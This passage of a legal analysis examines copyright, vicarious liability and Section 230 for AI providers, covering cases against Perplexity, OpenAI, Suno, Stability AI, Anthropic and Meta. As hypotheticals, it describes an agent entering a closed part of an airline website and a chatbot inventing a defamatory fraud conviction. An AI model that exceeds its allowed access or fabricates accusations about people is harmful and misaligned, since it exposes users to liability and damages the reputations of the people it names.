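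Retrieval ties the company's choices much more closely to the copying, because when someone asks the answer engine a question, the system decides which pages to fetch and which passages to give the model. According to MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026), the newspapers told the judge that Perplexity itself "scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" their work for use in its answers. Britannica argued in November 2025 that Perplexity was wrong to treat copying the articles and generating the answers as separate parts of its service, since both belong to one process, according to MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025).

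Garhart develops the same point by asking which act infringes. It could be copying an article from a website, storing it in an index, loading it into a computer's memory when a query arrives, or producing the final answer. Perplexity designed the system to do all of these, and Garhart thinks a court could find the necessary volition in that design. He expects the motion to fail at the pleading stage but is less sure about the final outcome.

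The publishers' better argument is that Perplexity's system picks the source when the user has not. A general appeal to design is too broad, because Cablevision also designed its system to record programmes and the Second Circuit did not hold that against it. The narrower argument would cover an answer to an ordinary question about the news but not an answer to a request for a named article.

The EU's Court of Justice will soon have to consider retrieval too. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, claims that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced its articles in 2023 and 2024. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether the chatbot's provider makes the reproduction when the user's instruction matches or refers to an article's text. In a non-binding opinion to the Court in November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar concluded that retrieving and reusing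 press articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) treats retrieval as an online use of the article in its own right, and addresses the copies made while producing an answer separately from the answer. This makes it harder to attribute the copying to the user, who retrieves nothing.

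### Prompts written to extract a text

The provider's best reply is that the user makes the copy when the user sets out to get a protected text. The newspapers' examples include prompts for the first five paragraphs of an article, for "exact passages" and for a detailed summary of a whole article. A user who types these has identified the work, wants the copy and knows that it belongs to somebody else. Even National Law Review, which doubts that users generally control outputs enough to be their makers, accepts that a prompt designed to elicit a protected work could supply the volition.

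A rule that ignored such prompts would also be harsh on a provider that had carefully trained its model not to repeat articles, since the provider would still be liable each time a determined user got round the training. The Netcom judge did not want to hold companies strictly liable when other people use their systems to copy, and the same concern applies here.

In May 2026 the newspapers replied that Perplexity cannot blame users for the outputs of a system it built, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Their reply does not answer the point about extraction, since Cablevision also built its system.

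If the newspapers' lawyers made the copies described in the complaints, those examples involved no infringement and show only what the engine can do. Nanonoble argued that the studios' tests of Hailuo involved no infringement for the same reason. The complaints describe copied answers for eleven registered works, out of the millions that the newspapers say Perplexity infringed, and Perplexity argues that nobody can infer from those examples what ordinary users receive. That is a reasonable objection to the evidence, but it does not help decide who made the copies that ordinary users did receive. Perplexity's logs would show how often people ask for named articles and how often the engine copies an article nobody asked for. The newspapers do not need those logs to survive a motion to dismiss, but their case on outputs may depend on them later.

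### Munich and the song lyrics

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. GEMA, the society that licenses songwriters' rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI, and the court ruled largely in its favor. The court reasoned that the prompts had been simple, and that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics and was responsible for how the models worked. The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it.

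The same judges developed their reasoning further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose service turns short text prompts into songs. GEMA had entered the lyrics, title and style of six hits, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and the service returned songs with recognisably similar melodies. Suno replied that GEMA had provoked the results with 338 prompts.

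Conventus Law reports that the court distinguished open-ended prompts from steering ones, which push the model towards a particular result by suggestion or evaluation. GEMA's prompts contained nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm, and the same words could go with completely different music, so the melody could only have come from the model. The court concluded that users had merely triggered the outputs and that Suno made the copies. It expressly refused to treat Suno like an online recording service whose customers make their own copies. It also rejected Suno's reliance on the German private copying exception because a company was making the copies commercially.

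The most doubtful part of the evidence was that GEMA entered each prompt, unchanged, between 4 and 176 times before it got a match. The court held that repetition is not steering, because the prompt and the model stay the same each time. That is right about where the melody came from, since repeating a prompt does not put a melody into the model. But GEMA chose which song to keep, and a user who has to try 176 times is unlikely to obtain the copy by accident. Suno can appeal, and Conventus Law expects an appeal to deal with this point.

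Under the Munich test, the maker of a copy is whoever determined its content, while under *Cartoon Network* it is whoever gave the command that produced it. The difference matters most when a user names the work. GEMA's prompts to Suno gave the title and all the lyrics, and an American court following *Cartoon Network* might well find that a user who entered them had selected the song. The Munich court called the same prompts open-ended. Its reasoning depends on the model having memorised the work and on the work appearing in response to open-ended prompts, so a provider whose model produces copies only after steering would need a separate analysis and might not be held responsible for them.

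The Munich court also held that the model contained copies of the six songs, because its weights preserved them in a form that prompts could extract. If American courts agreed, the company in example (c) could be directly liable for publishing its weights. The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States but did not decide whether the weights are copies under that law.

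### The person behind an AI agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for example by opening websites and filling in forms. In early August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered how the federal hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, applies to an agent. Masnick and Moody's *Perplexity stories*, a collection of Techdirt posts, reports the court's conclusion that a person, not the agent, "accesses" the computer. Masnick adds that the difficult part is deciding which person, and he warns in his headline that it might be the agent's user.

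The ruling concerns a different statute and does not bind a court in a copyright case, but it suggests how judges may respond to the comparison between a model and a painter. A human painter can be liable for copying a character but a model cannot, so the model's contribution must be attributed to either the person who gave the instruction or the company that built the system. Perplexity treats that contribution as nobody's act, which leaves the user as the only one who could have made the copy. If judges instead treat what the software does as some person's act, it becomes harder to ignore what happened between the prompt and the answer.

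Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book the cheapest flight, and the agent enters part of an airline's website that is closed to it. The traveller chose the goal, but the agent's design determined how it pursued that goal. It seems unfair to say that the traveller entered the site, for the same reason that it seems unfair to say that someone who asked a news question copied a Tribune article. The hacking law requires intention, so an innocent traveller would have a defence. Copyright law would not excuse an innocent user or company, so it matters more that judges correctly decide which of them made the copy.

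### The superhero, named and described

If the prompt in example (a) gives the superhero's name, *Cartoon Network* favours the company. The subscriber chose the character and gave the command, and the system carried it out. On this view the studio's direct claim over the output fails.

The studio would answer that the subscriber chose only the character and the model did all the drawing. It could rely on a question the Second Circuit left open, whether a contribution can be so great that the contributor is directly liable alongside the person who made the copy. That argument is much stronger for an image model than for a recorder. The company still seems slightly more likely to win in New York, where the Second Circuit's decision binds the trial courts. The studios suing Midjourney and MiniMax chose Los Angeles, where the Ninth Circuit also requires the defendant to have caused the copying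 but has not had to decide how that requirement applies to an image model. In Munich the company would probably lose, because a character's name gives the model no more guidance on how to draw the hero than a title and lyrics gave Suno's model on the melody.

If the subscriber asks only for "a hero in a cape above a city at night" and the service returns the famous character, the company should be the direct infringer under any of these tests. Its system supplied the protected work without being asked for it, as MP3tunes's system supplied album covers. Scalia's test leads to the same result because the content came from the company.

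Leaving out a character's name does not always change the result. A subscriber who describes the emblem, the colours of the costume, the home city and the secret job as a journalist has identified the character as surely as one who types the name, and may have left the name out to get past a filter. The court should ask whether the prompt singled out the work. A subscriber might also receive the famous hero by accident and then ask for ten more pictures of him. The company made the first copy, but the subscriber would have a much harder time denying responsibility for the other ten.

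## Control and profit: vicarious liability

Even if a company convinces a court that its users make the copies, the copyright owner can still claim that the company is vicariously liable because it had the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. The owner does not have to prove that the company knew of the infringement or intended it.

### From dance halls to Napster

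The rule grew out of the principle that employers are liable for what their employees do at work. The Ninth Circuit's *Fonovisa, Inc. v. Cherry Auction, Inc.* (1996) traces how American judges extended it to businesses that profit from infringers they do not employ. Judges held dance hall owners liable when bands played songs without permission, because the owners controlled the premises and the audience paid to enjoy the music. They did not hold landlords liable for tenants' infringing sales if the landlords did not know about the sales and had no control over the premises.

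In 1963 the Second Circuit held H.L. Green, a department store chain, liable for counterfeit records that another firm sold in its stores. Green did not know the records were counterfeit, but it took 10% or 12% of the firm's sales and could dismiss the firm's staff at any time. The court thought the result fair because Green could have stopped the sales and was taking a share of them.

*Fonovisa* concerned a flea market in Fresno, California, where the local sheriff had seized more than 38,000 counterfeit recordings in 1991. A year later, vendors were still selling them. The operator, Cherry Auction, compared itself to a landlord because it charged a low daily rent and took no commission. The Ninth Circuit rejected the comparison at the pleading stage because Cherry Auction could expel any vendor for any reason, patrolled the site and controlled who came in. The cheap counterfeits were also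 a "draw" for customers who paid for admission, parking and food, which gave Cherry Auction a direct financial interest in the infringement even without a commission.

Five years later the same court applied this reasoning to Napster, the music-sharing service. Napster reserved the right to close any account at its discretion, and it had told the trial judge about its improved methods of blocking users. The court treated this power to block users as control. Napster charged nothing, but its future revenue depended on attracting more users, and more music attracted them.

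The Ninth Circuit added that the rule from the Betamax case does not apply to vicarious liability, so a general chatbot's many lawful uses are no defence to it, though they almost guarantee that its provider will defeat a claim based on tailoring. The court also wrote that a company escapes liability only if it exercises its right to police "to its fullest extent". It limited that duty to "detectable acts of infringement" and to what Napster's own system contained, which was file names and not the music itself, so a company is not automatically liable for every infringement its filter misses. A company that hosts an AI model can detect much more than Napster could.

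### Why Cox's monthly fee was not profit from infringement

Sony argued that Cox was vicariously liable because it had kept known infringers as customers in order to keep their subscriptions. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument because Cox charged a flat fee, so keeping those customers proved only that Cox profited from selling internet access. Sony had no evidence that people chose Cox because it was lenient about infringement.

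The Supreme Court left that ruling in place because it reviewed only contributory liability, as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains. Justice Thomas's requirement of intent therefore does not extend to vicarious claims, and the older test still applies to them.

The Fourth Circuit's decision should not be read as protecting every flat fee. Cherry Auction also charged flat fees, as rent to its vendors and admission to its customers. The difference is why people paid. Fonovisa alleged that customers came to the swap meet to buy counterfeits, whereas people want an internet connection for almost everything they do.

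### Practical control and the hosted model

In the 2007 case about Google's image search, Judge Ikuta wrote that control requires both a legal right to stop the infringement and the practical ability to do so. Google could remove a link, but it had no power over the websites that had copied the photographs, so a vicarious liability claim based on their infringement was unlikely to succeed.

Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Rearden, LLC v. Walt Disney Pictures* (2025) summarises a more recent dispute over whether a defendant had the practical ability to control an infringer. A visual-effects contractor acquired a technology company's software for capturing actors' facial movements in a disputed sale, then used it on a Disney film. Disney's contract gave it broad rights to supervise the contractor and to end the contract over copyright infringement, and Disney representatives attended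 every relevant session. The trial judge cleared Disney of contributory infringement because there was too little evidence that it knew of the infringement, but a jury found it vicariously liable. The judge overturned that verdict for lack of evidence that Disney could in practice have controlled the contractor. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the jury had enough evidence for its verdict.

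The company in example (a), which hosts the model that draws the film superhero, has more control than Disney had. It can refuse the request or ban the subscriber, and its terms of use can reserve the right to do so. If the subscriber uses an app that another company built on the model, the host can cut off the app. No employee watches each request, just as no employee watched each Napster search. When music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, Anthropic did not dispute control in its motion to dismiss.

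A provider may not always be able to recognise infringement, since a subscriber may be drawing a parody or may work for the studio. This is a fair objection to a duty to stop every copy, but it does not show that the provider lacks control. The court expected Napster to search its file names even though some were misspelled. Building better filters also strengthens the evidence of control, which may affect how many requests a provider chooses to refuse.

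### What the customer pays for

For most hosted services the argument will therefore be about profit, and the company's pricing may decide it. Under a flat subscription, the company in example (a) earns nothing extra when somebody requests the superhero. It can rely on the Fourth Circuit's ruling unless the studio shows that infringing pictures attract subscribers. In California that draw need not be large, because the Ninth Circuit requires only that infringement cause a financial benefit, not that the benefit be a substantial part of the company's profits. The best evidence might come from the company's own records. If subscriptions fell after the model began refusing requests for famous characters, the studio would have a good case.

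A vicarious liability claim is easier to make when customers spend credits on each picture, because the company then earns money from the infringing picture. The company could reply that it would have charged the same for a lawful picture, but H.L. Green was held liable even though it would have taken its percentage on lawful records too.

Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted a vicarious liability claim at the pleading stage in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). She had dismissed the music publishers' first version of the claim in March 2025. The amended version alleged that Anthropic earned money each time a user requested the publishers' lyrics and again each time its API returned them, and that the lyrics drew customers to Anthropic's model, Claude. In October, Lee found these allegations sufficient.

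Her second reason is weaker than the first. The publishers said that Claude would be less popular without the large body of text it was trained on, which included their lyrics. That may be true, but text of all kinds makes Claude better at ordinary work. The allegation suggests that Anthropic profited from training on the lyrics, whereas the vicarious claim was about users who copied them. Concord later dropped its secondary claims, so no court tested either allegation against evidence.

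In June 2026, Lee again relied on the value of training data in *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Two owners of adult films accuse Meta of using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download at least 2,396 of their films to train AI models. Their vicarious claim concerns Meta's employees, not its models' users, so control was straightforward. On profit, Lee compared the collection of training data to Napster's growing music library, since a bigger and better collection attracts users in both cases. She rejected the argument that Meta had profited by saving licence fees, because the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019 that such savings are not a direct financial benefit.

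The comparison with Napster works better for Meta's alleged downloads than for a picture of a superhero made by a subscriber. The downloads supplied material that was supposed to improve the models, whereas the company that runs the image generator would have the same model to sell if the subscriber had never asked for the picture. A studio that sues over subscribers' pictures needs to show that people pay for the ability to make them.

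A draw is easiest to prove when famous characters attract the customers. If the company sells the "superhero pack" described earlier, charging a flat price should not protect it, just as a flat entrance fee did not protect Cherry Auction. Promotional tutorials about Spider-Man, like those alleged against MiniMax, would also be evidence of a draw. So would the pictures of Disney's characters that Midjourney allegedly uses to win customers. For a vicarious claim, the studios need not show that Midjourney's staff chose those pictures, only that the pictures attracted paying customers and that Midjourney could have stopped subscribers from making more.

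### Weights that the company cannot recall

In example (c), where somebody runs the published weights at home, the company is in a similar position to Sony after it had sold a Betamax. The company cannot refuse the request or close an account. A licence might forbid infringement and give the company a legal right to withdraw permission to use the model, but the company would still have no practical way to find the user or stop the machine.

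The nearest American ruling on AI concerns NVIDIA's scripts for downloading The Pile. Judge Jon Tigar let the plaintiff authors' contributory claim proceed but dismissed their vicarious claim, with permission to amend. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he found that they had alleged control only over NVIDIA's own tools, not any right or ability to stop customers from obtaining or using the books. He also found that they had not shown that access to The Pile drew customers to NVIDIA.

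Publishing weights therefore removes most of the risk of vicarious liability, although the company also loses the power to prevent harm. The position of a website that hosts models fine-tuned by hobbyists is less certain. It can delete a model, but it cannot control the pictures people make with copies they have already downloaded. Its control would matter much more if the model file were an infringing copy, because the site would then resemble a swap meet full of counterfeit recordings. The Munich court's view that weights can contain copies of songs would support that comparison.

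### Whether a model is an infringing copy

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, said that Stability AI had trained the model on its photographs. Getty withdrew its main copyright claims at the end of the trial, which left a claim for "secondary infringement". In British law, that term means dealing in infringing copies, for example by importing or distributing them, while knowing or having reason to believe that they infringe. This liability is for the defendant's own act, so Getty did not need to show that any user had infringed or that Stability could control its users.

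The claim depended on whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy", which can include an imported article if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the finished model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs, even if none remained inside it. Smith agreed that an "article" can be intangible, as Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* reports. But she called Getty's main argument "entirely misconceived", according to Sookman (2025) in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*. The finished weights were the product of patterns learned in training and had never contained or stored a copy.

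Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because earlier versions of the model had produced pictures bearing its watermark. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* explains that Smith held Stability responsible for these pictures, not the user who wrote the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data. An American vicarious claim depends on control over the infringer, whereas Smith relied on control over the model's training, as the Munich court did when it held OpenAI responsible for reproduced lyrics.

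Smith allowed Getty to appeal on secondary infringement, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. According to Popple and Acton (2026), the appeal will concern the meaning of "infringing copy" and will not reopen the question of whether Stable Diffusion stores the works it was trained on. If Getty loses, claimants could therefore still sue over a different model that had demonstrably memorised a work.

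A victory for Getty would go further than the Munich rulings, which depended on the judges' finding that the models contained songs. It could make the company in example (c) liable for distributing its weights in Britain even if nobody could extract any film stills from them, provided it knew or had reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy.

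## Section 230 and whether an output is the provider's own content

Section 230, the American statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post, matters for claims over harms from a model's output, such as defamation, fraud and physical injury. In example (b), where a chatbot tells a user that a named person went to prison for a fraud that never happened, Section 230 could defeat that person's claim however careless the company had been. The statute has no bearing on copyright claims against AI companies, because subsection (e)(2) provides that it does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property".

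Courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims covers state law. The Ninth Circuit limited it to federal law in 2007, so Section 230 can bar a state-law claim that a company exploited someone's name or face. The Third Circuit held in 2021 that the exception also covers state law, and let a television newsreader sue Facebook over an advertisement that used her photograph. A person whose face appears in an AI-generated advertisement may therefore be able to sue in the Third Circuit despite Section 230, without having to argue about who made the image.

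### Why Congress passed the statute

In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on its financial bulletin board that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for defamation. Under ordinary American law, a newspaper that prints a reader's defamatory letter is as responsible as the reader who wrote it, but a bookshop is responsible for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what the book contained.

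In 1991 a federal court compared the online service CompuServe to a bookshop, because CompuServe had no chance to review the newsletter at issue before it went online. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge compared Prodigy to a newspaper, because it published content rules, screened messages for offensive words and appointed people to enforce the rules. A service that removed nothing therefore ran less legal risk than one that tried to keep its boards decent. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) explains that Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove this reason not to moderate. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden had proposed it.

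Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information available through the internet or a similar service. Because partial responsibility is enough, the same item can have two providers. If a company and a user created it together, Section 230 does not protect the company, because the information did not come solely from someone else.

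Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that acts "in good faith" to restrict access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". An AI company might rely on it if a user sued because a filter had blocked a picture. It would not help the company in example (b), because the injured person objects to what the chatbot wrote rather than to anything the company withheld. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* adds that the provision assumes a service is moderating someone else's content.

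### Two tests from the Ninth Circuit

Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend put fake profiles of her on Yahoo, with nude photographs and an invitation to contact her for sex. A Yahoo employee promised to have them removed, but they stayed up for about two months. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that subsection (c)(1) protects a defendant only if three things are true:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
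2. The claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Someone else provided that information.

Section 230 barred Barnes's claim that Yahoo had been negligent in leaving the profiles up, because deciding whether to remove material is what publishers do. It did not bar her claim that Yahoo had broken its promise, since Yahoo's duty came from the promise and would have bound any company that made one.

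A hosted chatbot is an interactive computer service, a term that covers any service through which many users reach a server. A defamation claim always treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, but an injury claim about a product's design may not. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after three young men died in a car crash. The parents argued that the filter encouraged fast driving, a claim that did not depend on what anybody had posted. People who say a chatbot injured them can try the same argument, but a chatbot's design is harder to separate from what it writes.

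The hardest Section 230 question in most cases about AI is who provided the information. The leading decision on it is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who needed one. Users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the site used these answers and their stated preferences to decide which listings they saw. Two housing organisations argued that this broke the laws against discrimination in housing. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the questions or the matching system built on them, because the site had required the answers that allegedly made the listings unlawful. The court held that Section 230 did protect an open text box for additional comments, in which some users had stated racial preferences, because the site had published the comments as written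 and had not asked for anything discriminatory.

Under the court's test, a site counts as a developer of what its users post when it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". This test is unrelated to the copyright test of the same name that *Cox* ended. A site can help its users a great deal and keep the protection of Section 230, as long as it does not help make the content unlawful. The judges gave the example of a site operator who edits the sentence "X did not steal the artwork". The operator would keep its protection if it corrected the spelling but lose it if it deleted the word "not".

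### The provider as the author

The simplest argument against protecting AI companies comes from the definition in subsection (f)(3). When a chatbot composes a sentence that nobody has written before, the company that trained and runs the model is at least partly responsible for creating it. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Cox, who wrote the statute with Wyden, does not think it protects the company when a chatbot is the speaker. Wyden has taken the same position. Their opinions carry little legal weight, since judges interpret the words Congress enacted, not what two of its members said decades later.

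Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar comment in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and that Section 230 does not protect this. But he was asking the lawyer to assume the point so that he could ask a different question, and the Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230. His comment suggests how one justice was thinking, but it is not binding.

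In *Large Libel Models?*, law professor Eugene Volokh responds to the argument that a model only rearranges words it learned from other people. According to the Daily Journal, he points out that people also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have encountered, and that this does not excuse someone who assembles a defamatory sentence from them.

### The case for immunity, applied to the invented crime

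Defenders of immunity can point to a 2016 ruling on Google's search results. In 2012 Colin O'Kroley found that a search for his name returned an extract in which the words "indecency with a child" came just before the title of a lawsuit he had brought. The extract had joined two unrelated entries from a legal website, separated by an ellipsis. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Tennessee and neighbouring states, held that Section 230 protected Google because an automated process had only shortened and reformatted the website's text. Google's editing helped create the false impression that the entries were connected, but all the words came from the website.

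A chatbot also works automatically on text that other people wrote, so its provider could argue that an answer is a more elaborate extract. This argument fails on the facts of example (b), because other people wrote the words "prison" and "fraud" and the person's name, but none of them wrote that this person went to prison for fraud. If supplying the words were enough to make someone the provider of a statement, a person who wrote a new statement would not be its provider.

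A recent decision about LiveRamp, a company that sells access to consumer data, also goes against the argument. The judge held that LiveRamp was the information content provider of the dossiers it sold, which do not consist only of user-generated material, according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Goldman, a law professor who generally supports broad immunity, dislikes the judge's suggestion that a company loses protection by "shaping" content. His objection has force, because editors shape everything they publish and Section 230 protects editing. But it does not help the company in example (b), which created the accusation rather than editing someone else's.

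The user's prompt is the other possible source of the information. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports the view of the lawyer Jess Miers, then at a technology trade group, that users should be responsible because the output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions" they give. She concedes that this would be hard to prove in court. A prompt can also cause an answer without providing the information in it, as in example (b), where the user only asked who somebody was. The argument is much stronger if the user types "write a news report saying that this person went to prison for fraud", because the user has then provided the accusation and the model has mostly written it out at greater length. Even then, the model may invent a prison term, a judge and a quotation from a victim, which could make the report more damaging and more believable.

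Defenders also call a model a neutral tool that works the same way for lawful and unlawful purposes. American courts have often accepted this argument from websites. In 2019 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected Google and other search companies that had turned the false addresses of fraudulent locksmiths into pins on a map. The pins were new images, but the companies had made them by applying the same process to every business. The court did not decide that this neutrality alone was enough, and it mattered that the locksmiths had supplied the false locations. In example (b), the user did nothing wrong and had no false information to put into the tool. If a map had invented a locksmith at an address where nobody had claimed to run a business, the mapping company would have had a much weaker defence.

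The company in example (b) should therefore lose the protection of Section 230 on any of these arguments. The position is less clear if one company built the chatbot and another trained the model. GZERO Media mentions the open question of whether companies that use a language model on their own platforms would also be protected. The company that built the chatbot could say that the accusation was information "provided by another information content provider", namely the company that trained the model. This would put it in a better position than the model provider, although it chose to present the answers as its own product. The injured person would reply that it was also partly responsible, because it wrote the standing instructions and perhaps adjusted the model. That reply is convincing if the instructions told the chatbot always to give a confident answer about people, but weaker if the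 company merely passed the question and answer back and forth.

### A false report repeated accurately

Suppose a local newspaper wrongly reports on its website that the same person went to prison for fraud. When a user asks about the person, the chatbot finds the article and repeats the claim, attributing it to the newspaper. Without Section 230, the company could be liable for defamation, since American law generally treats someone who repeats a defamatory statement as having made it.

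The model's sentence is new, so on a literal reading of Section 230 the company is partly responsible for creating it. But the sentence is defamatory because of the false claim, which came from the newspaper. Under the Roommates.com test, the model has reworded the claim without contributing to its unlawfulness, much like an editor who shortens a letter. Section 230 should therefore protect the company. If rewording removed that protection, copying the whole defamatory article would be legally safer than summarising it.

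Small changes could remove that protection. If the newspaper reported that prosecutors had charged the person and the chatbot says the person went to prison, the error is the model's own, just as it would be if the model had deleted the word "not". The same is true if the chatbot confuses two people with the same name. An answer that leaves out "according to the newspaper" is a closer case. It repeats the newspaper's claim, but readers may trust it more because they take it for established fact.

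Even when a chatbot's summary is accurate, the company must prove that somebody else provided the information, because Section 230 is a defence. If the chatbot searched the web, the company can produce the article. If the model answered from what it had learned in training, the company may be unable to identify a particular source, and a matching sentence in the training data does not prove that the model relied on it. The source must also fit the statute's definition, which concerns information provided through the internet or a similar service. An article on a newspaper's website fits, but a printed book that the company scanned for training might not.

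### Advertisements that Meta's AI helped to write

American judges have come closest to deciding these questions in lawsuits over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over advertisements in which scammers used his image to promote sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's tools combined the scammers' pictures, videos and text in new ways, and used generative AI to produce the versions that people were most likely to respond to. A federal judge in the Northern District of California let the case continue because Forrest only had to allege facts that could affect whether the Section 230 defence applied. The judge found that he had done so, even though he "does not clearly allege how Meta's ad tools work", according to *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* on Eric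 Goldman's blog. Goldman thinks the judge should have stopped after finding that the parties disagreed about the facts.

*Bouck v. Meta*, decided by Chief Judge Richard Seeborg in the same court on 24 March 2026, was a stronger case for the claimants. They had bought nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company after seeing advertisements for investment groups. One appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, offering free trading lessons with daily returns of 30% to 40%. People who clicked on the advertisements joined WhatsApp groups, where the scammers persuaded them to buy the shares. The complaint described three of Meta's tools:

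- Flexible Format chose which of the advertiser's images to use, as well as the layout and where the advertisement appeared.
- Dynamic Creative combined the advertiser's images, videos, text and audio into a different version for each viewer.
- Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to write new text and alter or create images.

The claimants alleged that scammers had used these tools to produce at least 86 versions of the advertisements featuring Subramanian. Meta replied that the tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything fraudulent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces Seeborg's answer, which relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist. The journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement offering 10% weekly returns, and the tool added new lines, including one that promised steady weekly income from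 a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such lines without the scammers' "inspiration", but concluded that "that language is still the creation of Meta".

Seeborg made the right distinction. The journalist's request contained one fraudulent promise and the tool added another, so the journalist had not provided all the information that made the advertisement unlawful. The same reasoning would cover the earlier example of a fake news report if the model had invented a victim to go with the user's accusation. But Seeborg was ruling at the pleading stage, and although the experiment shows what the tool could do, it doesn't show which words the tool wrote in the actual advertisements. He also relied on *Forrest*, which he read as treating the optimisation of an advertisement's appearance as a sufficient contribution. That goes too far, because a better layout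 can make a false promise more effective but doesn't make it more false.

*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, suggests that the decision should worry many company boards. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who advise on advertising, social media companies may lose protection for whatever their generative tools produce if other courts follow the decision. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, offers a broader reading, on which Section 230 covers a model's output only when the model repeats a source or a user's text word for word. Seeborg did not need to go that far, because the tool had added false promises, which an accurate paraphrase would not do.

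On the same day, Seeborg applied Section 230 in *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned a similar fraud. These claimants objected to how Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and did not sufficiently allege that Meta had helped write them. Seeborg held that the scammers alone had chosen the false content and that Meta had only helped distribute it. He dismissed the case but, as Finnegan notes, allowed the claimants to amend their complaint. His two rulings put the boundary of Section 230 immunity between distributing content and generating it.

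Other appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts a 2019 Second Circuit decision with the Third Circuit's 2024 decision in *Anderson v. TikTok*. The Second Circuit protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested posts by Hamas to users. The Third Circuit refused to protect TikTok when its algorithm showed a child a video of a dangerous challenge, because it regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own expressive act. If choosing a video is a company's own speech, then composing a paragraph must be too, so a chatbot's provider would have little chance of Section 230 protection in the Third Circuit.

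The claimants in *Bouck* defeated Section 230, but in June 2026 Seeborg dismissed their case under a 1998 federal statute that bars certain state-law suits over false statements connected with the purchase of securities. Meta argued that if it had helped to write the advertisements, the suit was about Meta's own false statements, and Seeborg agreed. In July another judge in the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason. This bar is specific to securities fraud and would not affect a person defamed by a chatbot, but because of it *Bouck* produced no evidence about what Meta's tools had written.

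### Still no ruling on a chatbot's own words

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects what a chatbot writes in answer to a user. In August 2026, Crowell still described its application to recent generative tools as "an issue of first impression", meaning one that courts have not yet settled. Defendants have sometimes had other ways to win. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025 without relying on Section 230, after the radio host Mark Walters sued over a false accusation by ChatGPT.

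OpenAI has raised a Section 230 defence against the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The defence is difficult because the messages Raine received came from OpenAI's model, not another user. OpenAI can show that his own messages shaped the conversation, but as in example (b), that would not make him the provider of the replies.

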